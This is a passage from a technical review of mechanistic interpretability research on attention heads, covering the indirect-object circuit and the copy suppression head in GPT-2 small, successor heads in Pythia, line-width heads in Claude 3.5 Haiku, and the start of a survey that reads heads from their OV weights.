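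Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, had led GPT-2 to compensate for ablated heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect, though imperfect, in many late-layer heads across model sizes and families, on ordinary text as well as on selected tasks. An ablation that barely changes the output is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing.

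### Induction heads that detect duplicates

The S-inhibition heads get their information from the second "John", where two groups of earlier heads have written. Both groups attend from the second "John". The duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and the other group attends to the token after it ("went" in the example), as induction heads would. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also attended and copied like induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens.

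Copying "went" doesn't help with this task. The S-inhibition heads use the output of heads 5.5 and 6.9 as a signal that "John" has occurred before, and where. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads together. When the patched outputs carried the wrong position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When the positions were right but the names were different, the drop was less than 8% as large.

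In an OV table that ends in logits, these induction heads would look like copying heads, and on random tokens they are. But the table would miss their role in this task, which depends on what later heads read from their output. That information never appears as a next-token prediction at the position where the induction heads write it. Wang and colleagues did not work out how a head that copies a token also conveys a position. They also say they ran out of time to check these heads' OV matrices directly, so the evidence for this part of the circuit comes from attention patterns and patching.

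In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) split all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP layers into 442,368 small components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. They trained the decomposition on two billion tokens of text to learn when each component is active. One component in the output matrix of head 5.5 is active on repeated material, and a similar one in the duplicate token head 3.0 is active on repeated names. Both feed strongly into the value components of S-inhibition head 8.6, which respond more to the second occurrence of a name than to the first. This agrees with the route that Wang and colleagues proposed and supplies some of the missing detail.

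### Why the heads attend to "Mary"

Cao and colleagues applied the same decomposition to the name movers and negative name movers, using the single sentence about Mary and John. In negative name mover 11.10, three query components active on prepositions and verbs and one key component active on names account for most of the attention from "to" to "Mary". Deleting these components from the weights changed the attention pattern there. They found a similar set in name mover 9.6, with two query components active on prepositions and in contexts around a name, and one key component for names. The query components of both heads receive their strongest input from the same three output components of S-inhibition head 8.6.

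Heads 9.6 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" for much the same reasons, but 9.6 raises the name's logit and 11.10 lowers it. Here the OV circuits distinguish the two heads, and an analysis of attention alone would have put them in the same class.

The decomposition was less successful with the OV circuit of 9.6. The value component that mattered most at "Mary" is active on words for women, and it mainly promotes female names and suppresses male ones. Cao and colleagues found no component specific to "Mary". Gender is enough to choose between Mary and John, but it cannot distinguish two male names, as in "Justin and Daniel". It also cannot explain a copy score above 95%, which requires the individual name to be among the top five tokens. The head's OV matrix must therefore carry more than the labelled components show, and Cao and colleagues suggest that a finer decomposition might reveal it.

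Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied attention one sentence at a time. Their method splits a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. It then splits the residual stream into the signals that each earlier component wrote along each direction. It removes the most influential signals, one after another, until the head no longer attends to the token being studied. The removed signals caused the attention. A language model then writes a short description of each signal, based on the texts where that signal is strongest.

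One analysis found that GPT-2 small uses different signals depending on the order of the names. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is "Kelly", the second name of the pair. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", and name mover 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is "Justin", the first name, so a signal for the second name can't work. Head 9.9 relies on vaguer structural signals instead. Its OV circuit copies the name in both cases, even though the combined signals reaching its query point in partly opposite directions.

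This changes one detail of the 2022 account. Wang and colleagues had concentrated on the queries, reasoning that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. The marks on "Kelly" suggest that the keys matter too, at least when the indirect object comes second. The descriptions deserve some caution. A language model judged them, and 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that worked better than chance by Franco and colleagues' statistical test. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal.

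Adhikari's one-layer model with two heads showed that the task doesn't require such an elaborate arrangement. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, which is closer to GPT-2 because the second head can use the first head's output. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's query eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. Removing it from the values reduced accuracy by about 93%, and removing it from the keys reduced it by about 27%. As in GPT-2, where the head attended depended on information from an earlier head. What it moved also depended heavily on earlier information, whereas the values of GPT-2's name movers seem mostly to carry the name itself.

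### How much of "moves the indirect object" is in the OV circuit

The OV circuits of the name mover heads copy names in general. The sign of the copy score separates heads that make the copied name more likely as the next token from heads that make it less likely. The OV circuits contain no information about which name is the indirect object. That information comes from the duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads, which influence where the name movers attend.

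In an appendix, Wang and colleagues averaged out every head outside the circuit, then removed groups of heads within it. The logit difference was 2.11 without the three name movers but 0.24 without the four S-inhibition heads, even though every name-copying head remained. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result from interchange interventions, which replace heads' outputs at the last position with their outputs on another sentence. The smallest set of heads sufficient for the behaviour, at a threshold of 0.9, was three of the four S-inhibition heads, although the candidates included name movers 9.9 and 10.0 and several backups. No pair of heads anywhere in the model scored above 0.466. The S-inhibition heads probably have the larger effect because they steer all the name-copying heads at once, while replacing a few name-copying heads leaves the others working.

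Copying is still important despite these comparisons. An S-inhibition head can only steer attention, which would have no effect on the answer without a later head to write a name. Copying is hard to knock out because GPT-2 small has so many heads that do it. The 26 heads are also only part of the explanation. They reproduce 87% of the full model's logit difference, but Wang and colleagues found combinations of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the model preferred the subject by 1.1 logits.

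In one respect, the OV circuit describes these heads better than the task does. On repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no indirect objects and hardly any names, most of the name movers and backups still raised the logit of the token that came next in the repetition, and the negative name movers lowered it. Unlike "moves the indirect object", the description "copies what it attends to" fits both this behaviour and the behaviour on the sentences about Mary and John.

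## The copy suppression head of GPT-2 small

In the sentences about Mary and John, head 10.7 (also called L10H7) is one of two negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely. Training would be unlikely to preserve a head that did only this, so McDougall and colleagues studied it on OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's web training data. They read both of its circuits from the weights, then measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary text this reading explained.

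### Three steps

They named the head's main function copy suppression. In the text "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war", it works like this:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict "love", a word that the text already contains.
2. At "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love", because "love" is what the model is about to predict.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

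According to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the researchers' post about the work, GPT-2 small produces "love and love" with the head ablated. Web text contains many similar cases. In a passage about Adobe users who picked easy-to-guess passwords, the head makes a second "Adobe" less likely where "passwords" should come, and in one about stopping "cocaine and alcohol", it makes a second "cocaine" less likely.

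To check the first step, McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens to read the model's predictions partway through. It applies the unembedding to the residual stream as if no later layers existed. They looked at the 5% of predictions that the head improved most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80% of a sample of these, all three steps were visible: one of the model's ten most likely next tokens already occurred in the text, it was among the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. This sample covers only cases where the head was very useful, so it isn't evidence of what the head does the rest of the time.

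### The OV table

Most of head 10.7's effect is direct, so a table whose outputs are logits can capture it. Ablating the direct path raised the model's average loss of about 3.03 by 0.0102, while ablating all the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016.

McDougall and colleagues built the table from effective embeddings, the token vectors after the first MLP layer. Their test is the ranking test for copying with the sign reversed. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each token's effect on its own logit should be among the most negative entries in its column. That effect was among the ten most negative entries for 84.70% of the 50,257 tokens, and in the lowest 5% (roughly 2,500 entries) for 98.86%.

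Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the", "to" and "their". One possible reason is that a text containing "Adobe" is more likely than other texts to mention Adobe again, while one "of" barely helps predict where the next will come. Earlier heads would then not learn to copy "of", and head 10.7 would have nothing to suppress.

To test whether the table describes the head on real text, they collected every pair of positions in a sample of OpenWebText where the head gave the source more than 10% of its attention, and computed what the head moved from source to destination. In 78.24% of these pairs, the source token was among the ten most suppressed. The source vectors also contained whatever ten earlier layers had written there, so the table could easily have been wrong about them. The earlier percentage counts every vocabulary entry once and this one counts occurrences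 in text, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, replacing the real source vector with that of a bare token seems to lose little when describing this head's output.

In 42% of the pairs from the real text, the source was among the ten most suppressed tokens but another token was suppressed most, a pattern that the diagonal of the table does not show. In 90% of those cases, the other token was closely related to the source. For example, attending to "prisons" most strongly suppressed "prison", and attending to "Wrap" most strongly suppressed "wrapping". Related tokens have similar vectors, but the average cosine similarity in these cases was only 0.52, which McDougall and colleagues consider too low to explain the whole effect. They suggest "semantic copy suppression" as a better name.

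### The QK table

The OV table does not show when the head attends to a token. A head with the same table that always attended to the current token would only discourage immediate repetition. The claim that head 10.7 suppresses predicted tokens therefore depends on its QK circuit.

The QK table for this head has one row for each token the model might be predicting and one column for each possible source token. The columns use effective embeddings, as before. The rows use unembedding vectors, because earlier components raise a token's logit by writing along its unembedding direction. The diagonal entry was the largest in 95.72% of the rows. In those rows, if the residual stream at the destination contains only a prediction of one token, such as "love", the head gives that token a higher attention score than any other possible source token.

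This result is harder to interpret because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The same vector represents both the presence of "love" and a prediction of "love", so a head that only matched identical tokens might also pass the test. Such a head would attend from a second "love" to the first, regardless of what the model was predicting. It would not attend from "and" to "love" in "All's fair in love and".

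As a control, McDougall and colleagues put effective embeddings on both sides of the table, so that each row stood for the destination token instead of the predicted token. The diagonal entries then stood out much less. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head, matched much better with effective embeddings on both sides. The name mover heads did not match either way, and none had a median rank better than 561 for its diagonal entries with any combination of vectors the researchers tried.

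### Deleting everything except copy suppression

Both tables describe idealised situations, so McDougall and colleagues devised a test for real text called copy suppression-preserving ablation. It deletes everything except copy suppression from the head's direct output and measures how much the model's predictions change. The head's output at a destination is a sum with one term per source, and the ablation restricts this sum in two ways.

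The OV restriction keeps only the part of each term that lies along the source token's own unembedding direction, and only if that part is negative. When the head attends to "love", it can still lower the logit for "love", but the restriction removes everything else the head would have written from that position.

At each destination, the QK restriction ranks the source tokens by their next-token probability under the logit lens. It keeps the terms for the top 5% and replaces the others with their averages. At "and", the term for "love" would be kept because the model is predicting "love".

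To score the result, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p is the intact model's distribution over next tokens and q is the distribution after an ablation, the divergence is the sum of p · log(p/q) over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two are identical. With D for the average divergence over OpenWebText, the score is

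**effect explained = 1 − D(preserving ablation) / D(mean ablation of the head's direct effect)**

A score of 100% means the restricted head leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and a score of 0% means it preserves them no better than a constant output would.

| Restriction | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| OV only | 81.1% |
| QK only | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The score with both restrictions was higher on predictions where the head mattered more, and it was 88.1% on the 1% of predictions that mean ablation changed most.

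### What the 81.1% measures

The OV restriction keeps the model's real attention pattern, so the 81.1% in the first row can't be attributed to the OV circuit alone. At "and", the head still attends to "love" as strongly as it did in the intact model, so the score also depends on the computation that produced this attention, in ten earlier layers and in the head's own QK circuit. The restriction also uses the real vector at each source rather than the effective embedding from the OV table.

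The 81.1% therefore measures only how much of the head's effect, given where it attended, comes from lowering the logits of the tokens it attended to. A head with the same OV circuit but a quite different attention pattern could get the same score while suppressing different words in different places, and we would describe its function differently.

The 95.2% figure doesn't measure the QK weights either. The restriction selects sources using the model's predictions, which exist only when the model runs on a text, and the selected sources keep their real attention weights. The restriction is also lenient. In a text with 1,000 different tokens, it would keep 50, so a head that concentrates on a few tokens loses little as long as those few are among the 50. The figure does support the second step of the account, that the head attends mainly to tokens the model is predicting.

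Even the combined 76.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline. McDougall and colleagues applied the same ablation to every head in the last three layers. Head 10.7 scored highest, but many of the others scored above 50%, and most of those are not known to suppress anything. A high score is therefore weak evidence of copy suppression unless other evidence supports the same conclusion, as the two tables do for this head.

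The result also depends on using KL divergence as the measure. When measured by the change in the model's loss instead, the preserving ablation kept 82% of the head's average benefit, but it kept only 45% when increases and decreases in loss were both counted without cancelling. Head 10.7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, and the account describes its large effects much better than its many small ones. KL divergence is also least sensitive where the ablation deletes the most, because it gives little weight to tokens that were improbable to begin with, and the QK restriction discards the sources to which the model assigns low probability.

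### When and how strongly the head acts

McDougall and colleagues say they cannot explain exactly when copy suppression occurs in a given context, or how strong it will be. The difficulty is on the QK side. According to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, they long believed that the head's query depended mainly on the unembedding direction of the predicted token, because all their experiments seemed to support this. They then tested the idea causally by recalculating the attention to each source token using only the part of the destination's residual stream that lay along that token's unembedding direction, while leaving the OV circuit unchanged. This preserved just 25% of the head's effect.

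Two changes improved the figure to 61%. The first let the query also use the directions of related tokens, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and the second added a separate scale and offset for every token in the vocabulary. These scales and offsets were fitted to data, so the attention rule is no longer read from the weights. In 57 of 6,000 test cases, the predictions made with the reconstructed head still differed considerably from the intact model's. In 39 of those, the head had attended most to a capitalised word, so the reconstruction seems to miss some suppression of names.

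The idealised table also represents keys imperfectly. On texts where the head was especially useful, the researchers replaced the two most-attended keys with versions built from effective embeddings alone. Attention to these tokens had averaged 0.21, and the median change was a drop of 0.09. They then computed a better stand-in by running the model with each position able to attend only to itself and the start of the text, which reduced the median drop to 0.06.

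We don't know what the rest of the query contains, but on the sentences about Mary and John, it comes from the same heads as the prediction. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 make head 10.7 attend to "Mary", and the part of their output perpendicular to the unembedding direction of "Mary" contributes slightly more to this attention than the part along it. On ordinary text, removing either part tended to lower attention in the same cases. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the head has no second, unrelated reason for attending to a token.

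The OV table predicted what the head writes almost as well on real text as in the idealised setting. The QK table correctly identified the kind of token the head attends to, but a rule based on that alone poorly estimated how much attention the token would get.

### The head's part in self-repair

Copy suppression also explains some of the compensation that follows when researchers ablate the name movers. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation by later components to heads 10.7 and 11.10 together.

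Backup name movers respond in the opposite way. The name movers' output makes the backup heads attend less to the name it promotes, so when that output is removed, they attend more to "Mary" and copy the name. McDougall and colleagues found evidence for both responses in the weights by multiplying the name movers' OV matrices with the QK matrices of the later heads.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* attributes perhaps 30% of self-repair on ordinary text to the final normalisation rather than to later heads. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains.

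### Later tests and other models

The OV table doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones, so the head should suppress both. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this while re-examining three earlier studies, one of which had described heads 10.7 and 11.10 as helping the model recall facts. The prompts in that study state a falsehood, for example that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then repeat the sentence for the model to complete. GPT-2 small gave the true answer to 412 of 10,000 such prompts, and to 5,274 when the researchers multiplied the two heads' attention to the false answer by ten.

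When Campregher and colleagues then replaced the falsehoods with the truth, the same intervention made the model worse. It gave the true answer less than 90% of the time when they multiplied the attention by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten. They conclude that the heads suppress copying in general. The model's apparent gain in knowledge on the original prompts also owed much to hints. With the attention multiplied by ten, it was right 71% of the time when the subject of the sentence contained the answer, and 23% when it did not. The two heads varied in strength with the type of answer, such as a place or a language, but both always suppressed the copied word.

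Another method gives some support to the same account. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports interpretable directions in the outputs of the model's attention layers, including a family of "suppression features" that make the model less likely to predict a token from earlier in the text.

The QK table, which compares predicted tokens with source tokens, can also help to find such heads. In GPT-2 medium, the two heads that stood out most on this table were among the three that suppressed the right name most strongly in the indirect-object task. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia models with several billion parameters, and a weaker form in two Llama 2 models. They suspect that models with more heads spread the behaviour across them. They add in their post that many heads in Llama models have OV matrices with mostly negative eigenvalues, but that none they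 examined was as clean as head 10.7. Reversed copying is therefore easy to spot in a larger model's weights, but a head that shows it may not fit the rest of the account of head 10.7.

It is also unclear why models form these heads. One suggestion is that they reduce overconfidence, and removing head 10.7's direct effect does turn GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Another is that other heads first learn to copy too readily, and suppression develops in response. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports this order in three Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Early in training, the models gave the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, a higher probability than the correct name, because some heads were already copying it while the head that would later suppress it was nearly inactive. Moving that head's final weights into the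 early model closed 35% to 68% of the gap to final performance. The order fits the second suggestion, although Dahiya and Blondin say they cannot explain why copying develops first.

Their measurements also help separate the contributions of the two circuits. In the smallest of the three models, the suppressing head gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention when the model was most often wrong. A thousand training steps later, it gave the name 85%, close to the final 93%, but its direct effect against the name was only about a fifth of its final size. The head had almost finished learning where to attend, so most of the later growth in its effect must have come from writing more for the same amount of attention.

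## Heads with several jobs: a successor head and a line-width head

A single description fits head 10.7 of GPT-2 small fairly well, but most heads are probably harder to sum up. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of the same model in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild a vector from a few directions, called features, out of a large dictionary. For each head, they looked at the ten features to which it contributed most, and they judged that these belonged together for only 14 heads. This suggests about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they do several unrelated things on different inputs.

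They judged the features by eye, so they may have missed what some had in common. But they also checked head 10.2 without the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes the random-looking strings at the ends of web links. On test sentences for each task, ablating head 10.2 changed the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer.

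If a head is polysemantic, we can read one of its jobs correctly from the OV circuit and still not know how many others it has. Researchers have described two such heads in detail. They found one by searching OV circuits, then looked at what it did on ordinary text. They already knew one job of the other head, and found two more jobs by looking at its attention on ordinary text.

### The successor score

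A successor head turns an item in an ordered sequence into the next item, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". Gould and colleagues searched for these heads in the OV circuits of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models. Their test set has eight sequences: the numbers from 1 to 200, number words, ordinal words such as "first" and "second", letters, and the days and months, each in full and abbreviated. They built each head's OV table from effective embeddings. A token passes if its successor has a larger entry in the token's column than any other token in the same sequence. The successor score is the share of tokens that pass, and a head with a score above one half counts as a successor head.

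The test compares tokens only within a sequence. For "Monday", the entry for "Tuesday" must be larger than those for the six other days, but the entry for "morning" could be larger still. A high score therefore shows that the head picks the right day from among the days, but not that succession is the strongest effect in the column.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, although some models, such as GPT-2 Large, have none. In Pythia-1.4B, L12H0 (head 0 of layer 12) has the highest score, about eight times that of the next head. They also checked whether the first MLP layer was already producing the successor before the head acted. When they decoded that layer's output into next-token predictions, the successor was the top prediction less than 1% of the time. Typical predictions were "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday".

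### Mod-10 features and the bias towards larger numbers

One matrix can turn both "3" into "4" and "March" into "April" if the vectors for "3" and "March" share a part that represents being third in a sequence. Gould and colleagues looked for such parts by training sparse autoencoders on the effective embeddings of ordered tokens, most of them numbers. For each number, they found the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the successor.

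Numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 13 and 23, tended to have the same most important feature. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared their most important feature. Gould and colleagues call these ten features mod-10 features, because the last digit is the remainder after dividing by ten. When they passed only the feature for 3 through the OV circuit, it raised the logits of numbers ending in 4.

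The features also appear in tokens other than numerals. A linear classifier trained on numerals to recognise the last digit also gave the right answer for 94 of 102 other tokens, including number words, months and Roman numerals. The researchers could also change a token's place in its sequence. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the OV circuit favoured "eighth".

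Edits of this kind worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% of cases for months when the new digit was larger than the old one. Edits to a smaller digit mostly failed because the head favours larger numbers in general as well as the successor in particular. In the OV table for the inputs "first" to "tenth", the entries for later items are larger than those for earlier ones. In the twenties, two-thirds of the downward edits gave a result ten too high, which has the right last digit and is also larger than the original number.

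The mod-10 features don't show this bias when passed through the OV circuit alone, so the head must also use some other information about size. Steering with these features also failed for days and letters. The features explain only part of how the head finds a successor and don't account for everything in the table of ordinary tokens.

### What L12H0 does on ordinary text

Gould and colleagues then ran Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages of 512 tokens each from the Pile, the collection of text on which the model was trained. At every position, they mean-ablated the head's direct effect. Where this increased the loss, the head had been helping. They sorted these cases into four behaviours:

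| Behaviour | Condition |
|---|---|
| Succession | The correct next token is the successor of one of the five tokens the head attended to most |
| Acronyms | The correct next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most-attended token |
| Copying | The correct next token has already occurred and is one of the five most-attended tokens |
| Greater-than | The correct next token comes later in a sequence than one of the five most-attended tokens, but is not its successor |

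For example, the head helped to predict "15" after "low-dose administration of 14- and", and "MT" after "You are using Microsoft Test Manager (". Succession, the behaviour the head is named after, was its largest job but accounted for only 38.2% of the total reduction in loss. The other three behaviours made up about a third, and the remaining 28.7% fitted none of the categories.

These shares are approximate. They depend on where the head attended and what the correct answer was, and not on what the head wrote, so some matches could be coincidences. They also leave out every position where the head made the prediction worse. Gould and colleagues repeated the measurement with other kinds of ablation, including resampling, which replaces the head's output with its output on other text:

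| Ablation | Succession | Acronyms | Greater-than | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, resampling | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Indirect effect, average | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |
| Total effect, average | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |

Succession and acronyms account for much more of the direct effect than of the indirect effect, so a table that ends in logits is the right place to look for them.

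Gould and colleagues also tested 64 passages in which the next token continued a numbered list or a series of references. In all 64, ablating L12H0 lowered the correct token's logit more than ablating any other head did. So although succession is only one of the head's jobs, the model relies on this head for it. The greater-than behaviour also matches the OV table, which showed the bias towards larger numbers before anyone ran the model on text.

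### Were acronyms missing from the OV circuit?

The successor score could not have detected an acronym even if the OV table contained one, because the test used only ordered tokens and compared them only with one another.

Everything the head writes passes through its OV matrix, so the matrix must support the acronym behaviour. We can't tell from the successor score whether a table of single tokens would show it. If the column for "Test" raises "MT" along with other tokens that end in T, a wider search of the same table would have found the head's second job. Alternatively, earlier layers may add information at the position of "Test", such as that the word follows "Microsoft", and the head may turn that information into "MT". In that case, no search of the token table would find the behaviour.

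Both could be partly true. The token "MT" also contains an M, which is unrelated to the word "Test". The head might get the M by attending to "Microsoft" as well, or from the output of earlier layers.

Work on other models shows that OV circuits can reveal simple versions of this job. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied made-up names such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper", whose acronym GPT-2 small predicts one letter at a time. They chose words that the tokenizer splits after the first letter, so the model only has to turn a capital letter with a space before it into the same letter without the space. Four heads do most of this conversion. The expected diagonal was only faint in the OV table for head 8.11, the most important of the four, so someone checking the heads one by one could easily have missed it. It was clear in the sum of all four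 heads' tables.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, scored OV circuits on how well they map whole words to their first letters. Removing the high-scoring heads from Pythia 12B reduced its accuracy on this task from 91% to 34%, while removing random heads left it at 87%. The model therefore used the heads they had identified from the weights.

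A second test can also reveal a second job in a successor head. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) tested head 9.1 of GPT-2 small on the numbers from 1 to 97 and reported a successor score of 87% and a copy score of 59%, so at least 46% of the numbers must have passed both tests.

None of these studies examined L12H0, and an acronym token with several letters is harder to explain than a single initial. Still, the head's acronym behaviour is mostly direct, and the Pythia family has other heads whose OV circuits map words to first letters. A wider search would probably have found at least part of the behaviour in the OV table.

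### Looking for successor heads by their attention

One could also search for successor heads by where they attend. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tried this in three models of similar size: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu gave each model five consecutive items, such as days or numbers, and had it predict the next one. All three models had accuracies between 76% and 81%. Xu looked for heads that attend from the last item to itself, since that is the item to increment.

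The top candidate in OLMo gave 98% of its attention to the last item, and the one in OLMoE gave 95%. The top candidate in Pythia gave only 7% to the last item and 91% to the previous token. A successor head that attended to the previous item would predict the item the text had already reached, so the Pythia candidate probably does something else.

The ablation results also differed between models. Removing the top five candidates lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points in Pythia, 81 in OLMo and 2 in OLMoE. In OLMoE, removing a group of heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 58 points. The large drop in OLMo is hard to interpret because all five candidates are in the first layer, where removing five random heads lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average. Heads in that layer also run before the first MLP layer, so they cannot receive the effective embeddings that Gould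 and colleagues used to find successor heads.

Xu chose the candidates by attention and didn't calculate their successor scores. The results therefore don't show that the OV circuits of successor heads differ between models, and Xu may have missed some successor heads. Attention to the last item is also a poor way to identify these heads. To predict "15" after "14- and", L12H0 has to attend from "and" back to "14".

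### The line-width head of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The other head comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to compute both the length of the current line and the lengths of the earlier ones.

Several heads in the first layer estimate the length of the current line. Each attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its OV circuit turns the newline into an estimate of about four characters for each token in that initial stretch. The OV circuit alone shows that a newline maps to a particular character count, but explaining that count requires knowing how long the head keeps attending to the newline. Line-width heads seem to do a similar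 calculation for finished lines, attending from one newline to the previous one.

Gurnee and colleagues checked what else these heads do on a wider range of text. Some heads that normally attend from newline to newline also attended to the string "@@", which marks a new section in lists of changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line length, these heads attended to it, and this disrupted the model's newline prediction. Of the 180 two-character strings they then tried, most had only a moderate effect, and most of those with a large effect were related to code. A behaviour that is useful in code can therefore interfere with the task the researchers were studying.

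Luger and colleagues later used HeadVis to examine one of the line-width heads on a broad sample of text. They found three kinds of example:

- **Years:** The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- **Split words:** In a long word such as "interpretability", the head attends from "ability" to "interpret".
- **Newlines:** The head attends from a newline to an earlier newline, as in the line-break study.

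Most of the examples belonged to one of these groups. But tokens that look different to a reader can have similar vectors inside the model, so the three groups might still have been one job. To check this, they recorded the query, key and output for the pairs of positions where the head wrote the most. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three groups, which they had labelled by simple rules about the tokens without using the PCA, formed separate clusters in the queries, keys and outputs.

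The clusters in the outputs matter most for the OV circuit because they show that the head writes different things for its three jobs. But Luger and colleagues treat PCA as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect attention. Some heads, including an answer-selection head in the same study, also give no clear clusters. A more direct test, which nobody has yet done for the line-width head, would be to build three separate heads, one for each job, and show that together they reproduce the original head's output.

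When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They had expected a wider range after breaking down individual attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. In the examples with years, a feature for the token "1" at the source combined with a feature for the three-digit token at the destination, which suggested that the head would respond to any year from 1000 to 1999. Neither the attention examples nor the feature attributions had shown the cut-off, and Luger and colleagues do not explain it.

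The OV circuit could not have shown the cut-off either. A token's vector doesn't depend on later tokens, so in a fixed sentence the vector at "1" is the same whether the next token is "776" or "990", and the OV circuit maps it to the same output for every year. The cut-off must come from the attention scores, and finding it required varying the input.

### Why one head can do several jobs

Luger and colleagues point out that a head can do unrelated jobs without its output becoming ambiguous to later layers, while a single neuron cannot. An MLP neuron writes along one fixed direction, and only the amount changes. If the same neuron responds to years and to newlines, later layers receive some amount of the same vector in both cases and need other neurons to distinguish them. Spreading information over several units that each have several meanings is called superposition.

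A head can do two jobs without help from any other head by using a different dimension of its output for each. Suppose that a head writes (3, 0) for a year and (0, 2) for a newline. A later component that reads only the first coordinate gets 3 for the year and 0 for the newline, so it can respond to the year and ignore the newline. One that reads only the second coordinate gets 0 and 2, so it can do the opposite. Luger and colleagues have not established whether the line-width head works alone in this way or whether superposition is also involved.

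*Beyond Components* (2025) looked for this kind of division inside name mover head 9.6 of GPT-2 small. It split the head's computation into orthogonal directions and found that one separated people from actions, another marked important names, and a third responded to the start of a sequence. The orthogonality shows how one head has room for several jobs, but it doesn't prove that the model treats these as separate jobs, because the method always produces orthogonal directions.

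The jobs must still share the head's attention. This is a small problem for the line-width head, because its three jobs start from different kinds of token: the end of a year, the end of a split word, and a newline. The jobs of L12H0 overlap more. Gould and colleagues note that a text about "the First Limited Corporation" could continue with either "Second" or "FLC".

Models probably give one head several jobs because there are far more useful jobs than heads, and many of these jobs seldom come up at the same position. In Elhelo and Geva's survey, the share of heads with several kinds of function was mostly lower in larger models, which fits this explanation.

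A job can also be spread over several heads. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that this happens in real language models but had no confirmed example of a function that is hard to see in any one head but clear across several. Later that year, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* split a model's weights into small functional parts without assuming that each part belongs to one head, and reported that the parts it found in attention layers usually span several heads. If that is right, a complete list of one head's jobs would include fragments of jobs that make sense only together with other heads' weights.

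## A survey of every head in six models from OV weights

The studies of name movers, copy suppression and successor heads each searched OV circuits for one or two operations. Elhelo and Geva tested every head of six language models for 20 operations. The models were GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama 3.1 models, with a total of more than 10,000 heads. Their method, MAPS (Mapping Attention head ParameterS), uses only the OV circuit, without running the model. Their study is the strongest case for reading heads from OV weights alone, because they afterwards ran the models to check the readings.

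### Scoring a head on known pairs

MAPS uses the same table of tokens as the earlier studies, but turned on its side, with a row for each source token and a column for each possible output token:

**M = E · W_VO · U**

Here E is the embedding matrix, W_VO the OV matrix and U the unembedding matrix. As with the successor score, Elhelo and Geva usually used effective embeddings for E. They used raw embeddings for first-layer heads, and also for Llama 3.1 70B, where raw embeddings gave better results. The table leaves out the constant bias terms that some models add to value vectors and head outputs.

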